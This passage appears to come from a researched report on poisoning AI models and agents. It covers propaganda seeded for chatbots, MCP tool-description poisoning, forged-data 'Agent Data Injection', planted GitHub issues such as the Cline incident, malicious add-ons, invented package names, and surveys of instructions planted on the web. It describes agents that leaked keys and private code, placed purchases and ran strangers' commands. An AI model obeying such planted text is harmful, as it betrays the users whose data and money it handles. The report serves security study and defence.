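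The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably meant for AI models rather than human readers and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The term covers both developers training a model on the articles and a chatbot finding them in a live search. To support the theory, NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, cites a speech by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The speech shows that people in these circles had the idea, but NewsGuard connects Dougan with a separate set of fake news sites. Low readership alone also doesn't establish what the network's operators want, since unsuccessful propaganda has few readers too.

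NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as though the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's false stories.

A follow-up, NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), found that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. That figure includes answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim, so the comparable figure for March is about 52%. The chatbots seem to have improved a lot in two months, assuming the claims were equally difficult.

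Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged the grooming theory in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). In April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, asking each one four times in each place. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a site in the Pravda network. Only four answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

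Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite the network on all kinds of questions. The three questions on well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no citations of the network. Five questions about obscure claims that matched the network's own stories produced 20, and five adapted from NewsGuard's audit produced 14. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite these sites because little else is available.

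The two studies' citation rates are closer than their headline figures of 33% and 5%. About 12% of NewsGuard's answers linked to the network's false stories, and 8% of Alyukov and colleagues' answers cited the network at all. The studies differed more in how often chatbots repeated the claims, probably in part because of how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim and only urged caution. It did not publish results for each style of question, so readers can't tell how much its deliberately manipulative prompts raised the total.

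Data voids explain the pattern of citations well, but they don't rule out manipulation. Anyone who invents an event also creates a data void, because honest outlets have no reason to report something that never happened. Lawfare describes how propagandists can fill the void by repeating distinctive terms across many fringe sites. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this network did, because it copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject. Still, a network that publishes millions of articles a year could become the main source for many minor claims without targeting them.

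The study also provides little evidence about training data. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never cited the network. Those errors could have come from its training data, other websites or guesses. Copilot, by contrast, produced 28 of the 34 citations of the network, which suggests that exposure to the network depended heavily on the search system behind each chatbot. Some developers take precautions with training data anyway, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the network's sites from the text used to train a language model.

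### Later audits and why their results differ

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, according to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026).

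The British think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that 31% of the AI answers in the study used the outlet's narratives without mentioning their source, 52% refuted them, and about one in six supported or amplified them. In one answer, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials and cryptocurrency mining and cited the outlet.

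The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit, tested chatbots on claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated such claims in about 70% of their answers, though many of those answers gave a source or a warning. When asked whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact, so a single test can give a misleading result.

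The largest audit is Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Their software generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then scored the answers of five leading models.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 450 | 34% repeated the claim, some with a caveat |
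| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, some obscure | 416 | 5% confirmed the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented the claim as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 generated questions | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even on questions drawn from propaganda |

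Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits exaggerated the problem mainly because they were too small. Size alone can't explain the higher figures, because a small sample makes a result less certain without pushing it upward, and Alyukov and colleagues got the lowest figure from only 13 questions. Greene and Shapiro's other complaint, that auditors didn't make clear how they chose their questions, is more convincing. GDI deliberately chose questions that only unreliable sites cover, while Greene and Shapiro asked about a much wider range of subjects, including some with plenty of good reporting. Both results can be right, because a chatbot that handles most questions about the war well can still fail when asked about an invented battle.

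The risk to an ordinary user depends on how often people ask about such obscure claims, which none of these audits measured. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies should publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would help answer that question.

GDI also tried excluding 191 known sites from Claude's search results. The sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the exclusion list and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 versus 13 of 34). The sample is too small to show whether the list affects how often Claude agrees with the claim, though NewsGuard had warned that blocking the network would not affect the original sources of its stories.

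### Rankings, reviews and ordinary marketing

A company can use Germain's method to promote itself by publishing a list of the best products in its field on its own website and putting itself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says his experiment began with a tip that people across the internet were already manipulating AI answers this way. The earlier tests with fabricated product pages showed that how well this works depends heavily on the model.

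It is hard to decide which of these pages count as poisoned. An invented championship is a falsehood that somebody could check. "The best accounting software for small firms" is an opinion, and companies have always praised their own products. A comparison falls between the two when every statement in it is true but the author has chosen only the criteria that favour one product. A model can't identify the motive from the text, because an honest reviewer might have written the same words.

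The usual difference between marketing and deception is whether readers know who is speaking. Anyone who opened Germain's article could see that the winner had written it, and would probably have taken the ranking less seriously. When a chatbot gives the ranking as its own answer, users lose that warning. An agent can therefore make an open advertisement look like independent advice, even if the advertiser never meant to deceive anyone.

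Naming the source would restore some of that information. If an answer begins "according to the company's own website", the user can discount the claim, much as they could when Claude mentioned Russia's defence ministry. This helps less with fabricated reviews, where a seller poses as a satisfied customer. The agent would attribute the praise to a customer who does not exist, and would need information from outside the page, such as the shop's purchase records, to discover this.

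## Poisoned APIs, tools and code repositories

An agent checking a review against a shop's purchase records would normally use an API (application programming interface), which returns data to a program instead of showing a page to a person. The reply usually consists of named fields, such as the buyer's name, the date and the price. The shop's systems fill in some of these fields, but customers write others, such as the review text. An API can therefore return text planted by an attacker even when its operator is honest.

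### Where untrusted text gets in

Many agents connect to such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A service's operator runs an MCP server, which offers tools such as "send an email". The agent's software, called the client, requests a list of tools from each server. The list gives each tool's name, a written description and the inputs it needs. The client copies this information into the model's context to show which tools are available. When the model requests a tool, the client passes the inputs to the server and adds the reply to the context.

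The server's operator writes the tool's description, which enters the agent's context before the agent uses the tool. The data a tool returns can be false because the operator is dishonest, or because an honest operator passes on something a stranger wrote. Documentation is a third route for attack, since agents often read it to learn how to call an API. The fake Python library described earlier used its documentation to demand payment.

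Agents have some reason to trust structured data more than prose. A mail service fills in the sender field of an email, while the sender can write anything in the body. An agent told to act only on a manager's requests has to rely on the sender field. Structured data also gives fewer clues that it is false. A false number in a price feed has no author, argument or odd wording that a model could question.

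### Invariant Labs' poisoned calculator

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) showed that a tool's description can be enough to take over an agent. The company, which develops security software for agents, built a malicious server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and include their contents as an extra input. When the researchers connected the server to the coding tool Cursor, the agent sent it a key for logging in to remote computers and a settings file, which can contain passwords for other services. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

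In a second experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted server for sending email. This time, the calculator's description included a false rule that the email tool had to send every message to a particular address. Cursor's agent sent all emails there, even when the user named a different recipient. The agent didn't have to use the calculator for the attack to work, because the client had put both servers' descriptions into the same context. A user who checked which tools had run might see only the trusted email tool.

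A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes another of the company's demonstrations from that month, in which a server offered a random fact of the day, then changed the tool's description and got the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number. A prompt that clearly showed the recipient and the whole message would have given the user a chance to stop this, so SmarterArticles goes too far in concluding that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant.

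These were prepared demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how reliably they worked. Willison sees them as part of a wider pattern in which attackers can misuse an agent's tools whenever an agent that acts on a user's behalf also reads untrusted text.

### What has changed since April 2025

Invariant Labs recommended that clients show users the full description of each tool and reject any description that has changed since the user approved it. Ten days later, the company released a scanner that looks for poisoned or altered descriptions (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025).

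Some clients have improved their approval checks. In August 2025, the security company Check Point disclosed that Cursor asked users to approve an MCP configuration only once, so an attacker with access to a shared project could later replace it with a malicious one. By then, Cursor had released a version that asks again after any change. But this protects only the configuration file on the user's computer, and a remote server can change its description without touching that file.

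Changes to the Model Context Protocol have mostly concerned identity and access. The June revision (2025) requires clients to specify which server an access token is for, which prevents malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for other services. It also added a page of security advice, which the November revision (2025) updated.

Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, calls the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) its biggest update since launch. Under the new rules, a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This should make honest servers easier to inspect, but a malicious server can ignore the rule or change its description for everyone at once.

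Servers can also label their tools, for example as only reading data and never changing it. The main weakness of these labels is that the server writes them, so a malicious server can label a dangerous tool as safe. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore tells clients not to trust the labels unless they trust the server. Even with these measures, models remain exposed because they have to read something about a tool to use it, and that text normally comes from the tool's supplier.

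### Agent Data Injection

A filter might recognise the commands in a poisoned description. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that forge data instead. The agent still carries out its user's task, but acts on the wrong object or believes the wrong person.

They divide what the agent reads into instructions *I*, trusted data *D<sub>T</sub>* and untrusted data *D<sub>U</sub>*. Trusted data comes from the tool itself, such as an email's sender field. Untrusted data includes anything a stranger can write, such as the email's body. The attacker adds text *D<sub>A</sub>* to the untrusted part, and the attack succeeds when

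$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,\;D_U\Vert D_A))\approx \mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T\Vert D_A,\;D_U))$$

The double bar means that one text is embedded in the other. The left side is what the model receives, with the attacker's text in the untrusted part. The right side has the same text in the trusted part. The two sides are approximately equal when the model behaves as if the tool itself had supplied the attacker's text. With an ordinary planted instruction, the model would behave as if the text belonged to *I*.

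The attack exploits the way models read the punctuation and line breaks that an agent's software uses to separate records. An ordinary program finds these boundaries with exact rules, but a model infers them, so text that only resembles a boundary can make one record look like two. A product review might then appear to contain a button, or a comment might appear to contain a second one by someone else.

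Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on real products:

| Forged data | What the agent did | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| A button on a shopping page | Clicked "Buy Now" while summarising reviews | Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| The author of a comment | Ran a stranger's command as though a project's maintainer had suggested it | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
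| The record of an earlier check | Accepted malicious code without reading it | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

They also got ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong sender of an email.

The researchers tested how easily six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2025, confuse the two kinds of data. The models accepted forged values in 31% to 43% of attacks on JSON, a common format for data with named fields, and in 33% to 100% of attacks on web page data. Forgeries that formed a complete JSON record succeeded more often than loose fields, which succeeded in 12% to 20% of cases. Correct structure therefore seems to make false data more convincing, although the experiment didn't compare structured data with prose.

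#### Why filters and approval prompts miss it

A filter that looks for commands is poorly suited to detecting a forged author's name or button label. Choi and colleagues tested one such filter, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency. It caught 326 of 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 data forgeries. The comment attack does suggest a command, but the command looks authorised because the user has asked the agent to apply the maintainer's fix.

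Checking whether an action fits the user's request doesn't help much either, because the agent is still doing the task it was given. A second safety tool, which makes this check, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and sent the other 14 to a person for review. It gave the correct reason for only one of those 14.

The people approving an action may also see too little to notice the attack. Choi and colleagues report that Claude in Chrome asked for approval before clicking but didn't identify the button. *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese IT services company FPT IS, instead describes the user approving a plan before the agent has read the page. Either way, the user has no warning of a purchase. The coding agents showed the exact command, but their explanation wrongly attributed it to the maintainer.

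FPT IS reports that data forgeries succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the defence. Its statement that defences which stopped nearly all planted instructions let forgeries through half the time describes only the worst result. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, obeyed only 0.2% of the planted instructions even without any added defence, so the defences account for little of the low rate. The comparison is also uneven, because the planted instructions came from an existing benchmark, while Choi and colleagues designed the forgeries for this study.

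#### Disclosure and fixes

According to FPT IS, the researchers told the affected companies in January 2026, six months before publishing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser did not reply. Choi later told The Hacker News that the team had not heard of any released or planned fix. In July, the team repeated the shopping attack on Claude for Chrome with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest models available to them, and it still worked. *Agent Data Injection* reports that a request to summarise reviews ended in a one-click order. FPT IS adds that the model recognised the trick afterwards and refused to click "OK", but it had already placed the order.

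OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, already had a good defence against the shopping attack. It gives each button a random identifier that an attacker can't easily predict, whereas the three vulnerable agents numbered buttons in order. Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to field names in their simulated services, and the attack success rate fell from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in an account. An agent adding up the transactions included the false one without looking up any particular field.

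Only one defence in the study stopped every forgery. It tracked where each piece of data came from and restricted how the agent could use it. With this defence, the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

### Planted text in code repositories

On GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, people report problems in "issues" and propose changes in "pull requests". Anyone with an account can do either on most public projects. Coding agents read these issues and pull requests to decide what to fix.

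FPT IS describes two demonstrations in which agents exposed private code after reading planted text. In May 2025, Invariant Labs planted an issue in a public repository and asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent collected information from the user's private repositories and published it in a pull request. In July 2026, Noma Security got a similar result from GitHub's own agent workflows, which copied private content into a public comment. GitHub had given its agents read-only access by default and used software to check their output, but Noma got past these protections by adding one word to the planted instruction. In both cases, the agent could read both private data and a stranger's text, and could publish what it read.

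Other researchers attacked agents that review code automatically. The security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed "Comment and Control", a technique that worked on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot Agent, according to Digital Today. In one case, a planted pull request title led Claude Code to reveal login credentials in a security report. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports further flaws presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released mitigations. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which material Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended.

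Some repository files are meant to instruct agents, such as AGENTS.md, which can explain how to build and test a project's code. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers can abuse such a file to make agents run malware. Malicious instructions in AGENTS.md are harder to filter than a planted comment because the file normally contains commands. SmarterArticles notes that agents reload configuration files in later sessions, so one planted file can keep affecting agents long after the first task.

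#### The Cline incident

One attack of this kind, against the popular coding agent Cline, reached thousands of computers. Cline's makers used Claude to sort issues reported on GitHub. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that a planted issue title could make Claude run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the keys Cline used to publish new versions. Khan made this public on 9 February 2026, and Cline shut down the vulnerable workflow, but a publishing key remained active. According to *Clinejection*, someone else had found Khan's tests and used the same weakness against Cline.

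On 17 February, an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool appeared on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The release was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so before Cline withdrew it. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage seems to have been small, but whoever published the release could have used the same access to deliver malware. Most of those affected were exposed only because they installed software from a company whose agent had read the poisoned issue.

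### Marketplaces for agent add-ons

Users can extend an agent with MCP servers or with "skills", which are folders of instructions and sometimes code for a particular kind of task. Many come from public marketplaces where anyone can publish.

In February 2026, Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious software add-ons, examined all 2,857 skills listed on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. It classed 341 (about 12%) as malicious and linked 335 to a single campaign. Many looked like useful tools but told the user to install a "prerequisite" that was password-stealing malware. The count does not measure how many people installed them. OpenClaw responded by scanning new skills for malware. Such scans can catch a known malicious program more easily than a harmful instruction written in plain English.

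An add-on can also turn malicious after people come to rely on it, as Koi Security found in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (2025). A developer published postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the company Postmark. Fifteen versions worked as promised, but the next secretly sent the developer a copy of every email. Postmark had no connection with the package.

Koi assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, and so estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. The developer removed the package from npm after Koi's inquiries, but this did not remove copies already installed. The server's code did the copying, so the attack didn't need to deceive a model, and a check of the tool's description would have found nothing wrong.

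### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers the name of one of these packages and uploads malware under it, the next person or agent to follow the recommendation will install the malware. Security writers call this "slopsquatting", after typosquatting, the older practice of registering common misspellings.

The most cited measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names in the code against the official registries. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names, too many for an attacker to register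 easily.

But an attacker with access to the model could find invented package names that recur by asking it ordinary programming questions. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same invented name appeared all ten times.

These rates probably don't describe current agents well, because the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and had no tools for searching the web or checking a registry. *Library Hallucinations in LLMs* (Twist and colleagues, 2025) later examined how mistakes in the user's request affect the result. A one-letter misspelling of a library's name led models to use a nonexistent library in up to 26% of tasks, and they accepted a wholly invented name in up to 99%. Because these are maximums rather than averages, they don't show that the problem has grown since the USENIX study,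 but they do show that a model could use a false name planted in documentation even if it would never have invented that name.

A test with a harmless package suggests that people do install packages whose names models have made up. In 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models had often recommended although no such package existed. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Some of the downloads came through the installation instructions for a project by the Chinese company Alibaba, which had included the name.

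An agent can check whether a package exists before installing it, but this catches a wrong name only if nobody has registered it. Once an attacker has registered the name, the check passes and the agent needs other evidence, such as the package's age, its publisher and whether the official project links to it. The package's own page is weak evidence because the attacker writes it.

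## What surveys of the open web have found

Most of the attacks described so far are demonstrations or single incidents, which show what is possible but not how common such attacks are. To measure that, researchers search archives of the public web for text addressed to AI systems. They look for planted instructions rather than planted falsehoods because software can search for the wording of a command.

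### How Khodayari and colleagues searched

The most detailed survey is by Khodayari and colleagues. They processed about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (individual site names). They collected known attack phrases from research papers and incident reports, then varied the wording to produce a list of 3,963. Their software searched every page and the headers sent with it for these phrases.

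The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. More than half were harmless, because tutorials, code examples and news articles quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups, inspected those outside headers and kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system. They accepted matches in headers automatically, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. This left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages. The assumption about headers is reasonable, but about half of the instances depend on it.

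The researchers then searched Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses directly and so can find servers that no web page links to. These searches brought the total to 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

### About eight pages in a million

Only the Common Crawl part can show how common planted instructions are:

$$\frac{9{,}676\ \text{pages}}{1.2\ \text{billion URLs}}\approx 8\ \text{per million}$$

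That is about one page in 124,000. This rate excludes the pages from Censys and Shodan, because the researchers found those by searching for the phrases. The paper's abstract gives the 1.2 billion addresses alongside the combined total of 11,700 pages, so a reader could easily calculate a rate that is too high.

The 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each. One wording, which asks the model to tell a story, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts. Removing it from those hosts would lower the rate for the whole web from about eight per million to about seven.

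The rate also describes archived pages rather than the pages agents read. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Since agents tend to cite sites with more traffic, an ordinary agent may encounter fewer than eight pages with planted instructions per million. An agent searching for jobs may encounter more, because job sites, like shopping and web-hosting sites, had higher rates even among the popular domains.

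### A few wordings, copied many times

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions into 363 templates, grouping those that differed only in small details, such as the subject of a requested story. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of all instances, and 144 appeared only once. The most common template, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times across 373 hosts.

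Another template instructs the model to return a fixed text indefinitely. It appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the combined collection. A header named X-LLM appears on 1,017 hosts, so these are probably the same servers. If so, one operator's choice or one product's default setting may account for about a thousand hosts.

Khodayari and colleagues also report that 99% of the instructions tell the model to abandon its current task, and conclude that defenders should concentrate on detecting such commands. But the search phrases were largely commands to drop earlier instructions, so the search was bound to find them. The 99% figure is therefore little evidence of the methods used by attackers who word their instructions differently.

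### What the instructions ask for

The researchers read each group of instructions and inferred its purpose. Some instructions have more than one purpose, so the numbers below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Typical request | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | Return random numbers or repeat a word endlessly | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | Do not train on this text or reuse this profile | 4,093 | 1,795 |
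| Expose AI visitors | Include a given phrase in the reply | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve a reputation | Recommend this product or cite this page | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | Reveal hidden instructions or secret keys | 13 | 10 |

Information theft is very rare, and the list has no category for unauthorised payments. In the disruption category, 157 instances on 24 hosts contain commands that could do damage, such as deleting files or database tables. In the reputation category, 542 instances are instructions for the model to cite a page as an authority, but 541 of them match a template found on a single host.

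Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, which makes the web look more hostile than it may be. One of their examples is a request for random numbers, followed by a statement that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. Its author was evidently trying to keep AI companies away. The researchers conclude that most of the instructions target programs that collect web pages in bulk, and that the main conflict is between publishers and automated data collection.

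Other instructions seem aimed at search assistants, hiring software and customer support agents. Those aimed at support agents are few but could matter more, because these agents may have access to customer records and payment systems.

### Mostly in headers and hidden code

About 51% of the instances were in response headers, 47% in the body of the page and 2% in files for crawlers, such as a site map. Nearly 2,000 of those in the body were in structured data meant for search engines. In January 2026, the researchers opened the live pages in a browser to check the instructions in ordinary page elements, and found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible. Visible instructions therefore made up less than 2% of the whole collection.

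A site owner can add a header to every page by changing one setting, which may explain why headers are so common even though many agents never read them.

A later study, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), counted far fewer injections in headers. The security company Signals Corps scanned 217 million responses in Common Crawl and found 7,959 sites sending headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues counted 5,408 header instructions in their part of Common Crawl, but their sample was more than five times as large, and they counted a header again on every page that carried it. They may also have defined injection more broadly, since they accepted every header containing one of their phrases.

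The definition matters just as much for llms.txt files, because researchers differ on whether to count a file that gives models instructions as an attack or as marketing. Signals Corps found injection attempts in the files of only two of 113,457 sites, while the cloaking study described earlier found about 70 sites giving models instructions this way in a far smaller sample.

### How long the instructions last

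Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to find out how old the instructions were. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93% already contained an instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. Many of the instructions therefore date from 2024 or before.

These figures can't show whether the practice is growing. The researchers sampled only pages that had an instruction in October 2025, so they missed pages whose owners had removed one before then. By January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared, in some cases because a job advertisement had closed or a form had changed. Some sites might still have had the instruction but withheld it from automated browsers, although the researchers reloaded pages by hand to check.

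### Whether models follow them

In the summarising test described earlier, models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials (1.6%), mostly when they received the page as plain text rather than in a format that kept its structure.

The table groups the 13 models by size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

| Models | Trials | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the instruction |
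|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, 8 to 70 billion | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, 70 billion or more | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed models of unknown size | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The often-quoted maximum of 8% is the rate at which the three small models followed instructions on plain text (24 of 300 trials). The other groups followed 2.4% to 3.4% of instructions on plain text. A developer who uses a small, cheap model to process pages stripped to plain text therefore combines the two riskiest choices in the test.

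In six trials, a model warned about the planted text but still followed its instructions, for example by switching to German.

The low overall rate reflects the instructions currently on the web, most of which are crude, and is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. The models also had no tools and were only asked for a summary, so a model that followed an instruction only produced an odd summary. Khodayari and colleagues think agents with other tasks could be either more or less susceptible.

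### Google's sweep

Google also used Common Crawl, whose monthly collections each contain two to three billion pages. Google's researchers searched these for common attack phrases, used the Gemini model to assess what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and then reviewed the results by hand.

They needed the extra steps because most of the matches were harmless writing about prompt injection. Using Gemini adds a risk, because a passage written to mislead a model might cause Gemini to classify it as harmless. Khodayari and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to be cautious about using language models as detectors.

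Besides jokes, marketing and deletion commands, Google found a small number of attempts to steal data. These were simpler than it had expected, and the example it published came from a site owner running an experiment. Researchers had described more advanced methods in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them.

Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

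The increase is hard to interpret because Google doesn't say how many malicious cases it found in either month or how many sites they came from. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one site could contribute hundreds of pages. If Google's starting number was small, a few site owners could account for the whole increase. Help Net Security called it a "sharp uptick", but a relative increase doesn't justify that description without a baseline.

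### Unit 42's cases and the page aimed at ad reviewers

Security companies have published individual cases rather than figures for how common poisoned pages are. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on data from systems the company monitors. Its main example is a page that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, which advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page's hidden text included a claim that the advertisement had already passed a compliance check and an instruction for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it.

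This page took far more effort to make than the ones asking for random numbers. It contained 24 attempts to plant an instruction, using different methods to hide and disguise the text, and labels in its code numbered them as layers. Some of the text appeared only after a delay, when a scanner might already have finished. The seller was clearly trying to get a fraudulent advertisement past a reviewer. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad-checking system in actual use.

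Unit 42 describes twelve more cases. Five involve money or fraud:

- A page imitating a betting site told AI systems that it was the only trustworthy source.
- A script told agents to sign the user up for a paid plan.
- A page selling running shoes told agents to buy a pair.
- A site offering 3D models directed agents to a donation link.
- Hidden text on two related sites told agents to send $5,000 to a personal payment account.

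The others include commands to delete data, a request for a company's contact details, a request on a personal site to rate its owner as an outstanding job candidate, and a spa's request for only positive reviews.

Unit 42 rates eight of the twelve cases as high or critical. These ratings measure how much harm would follow if an agent obeyed, not how likely that is. One critical case is a page containing a command for AI systems to wipe their own disks, meant to stop them from collecting its content. Its author may have been an angry publisher rather than a criminal, and the command would work only on an agent that could run it and did not refuse.

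Unit 42 also breaks down all the cases in its telemetry but doesn't give the total. The most common purpose was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), which Unit 42 rates as low in severity. Data destruction accounted for 14.2% and attempts to get past AI content moderation for 9.5%. Visible text was the most common delivery method (37.8%), whereas Khodayari and colleagues found hardly any visible instructions. The two groups used different sources, and half of Khodayari and colleagues' cases were in headers, which aren't among Unit 42's main methods.

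### Forcepoint's ten cases

Forcepoint's researchers searched public websites for four well-known phrases. Sewani reports the results in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published the same week as Google's results. Two of the ten cases involve money. One is a site that used its metadata to send agents to a donation link, and the other is the $5,000 page that Unit 42 had already reported. Because the companies' lists overlap, adding them together would overstate the number of attacks.

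The remaining cases vary. One site had instructions to credit its author in summaries and repeatedly insert the word "cows". Text on another used a copyright claim to try to make the model refuse to discuss the page and write a poem about corn instead. A third had instructions for agents to open an administrator's page, and a fourth had a command to delete what looks like a backup folder.

Sewani tends to choose the most threatening explanation. In one case, hidden text contains a request for a secret key and an instruction to AI assistants not to reveal "the flag". Sewani classes this as an attempt to steal credentials. But "flag" is also the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so whoever wrote the text may have been trying to stop players from getting an AI to solve a puzzle. In another case, the code contains the label "AI funnies". Sewani interprets the label as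 cover for a sophisticated attack, but whoever wrote it may have been joking.

Sewani also argues that the same wording appearing on several sites points to "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". This is weak evidence, because the researchers found the pages by searching for four fixed phrases, and because people copy jokes and protective notices from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition in a much larger collection, and state that their data do not show coordination. They argue that planting instructions is becoming routine, which fits the evidence better than Sewani's explanation.

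### "Actively weaponized" or mostly pranks

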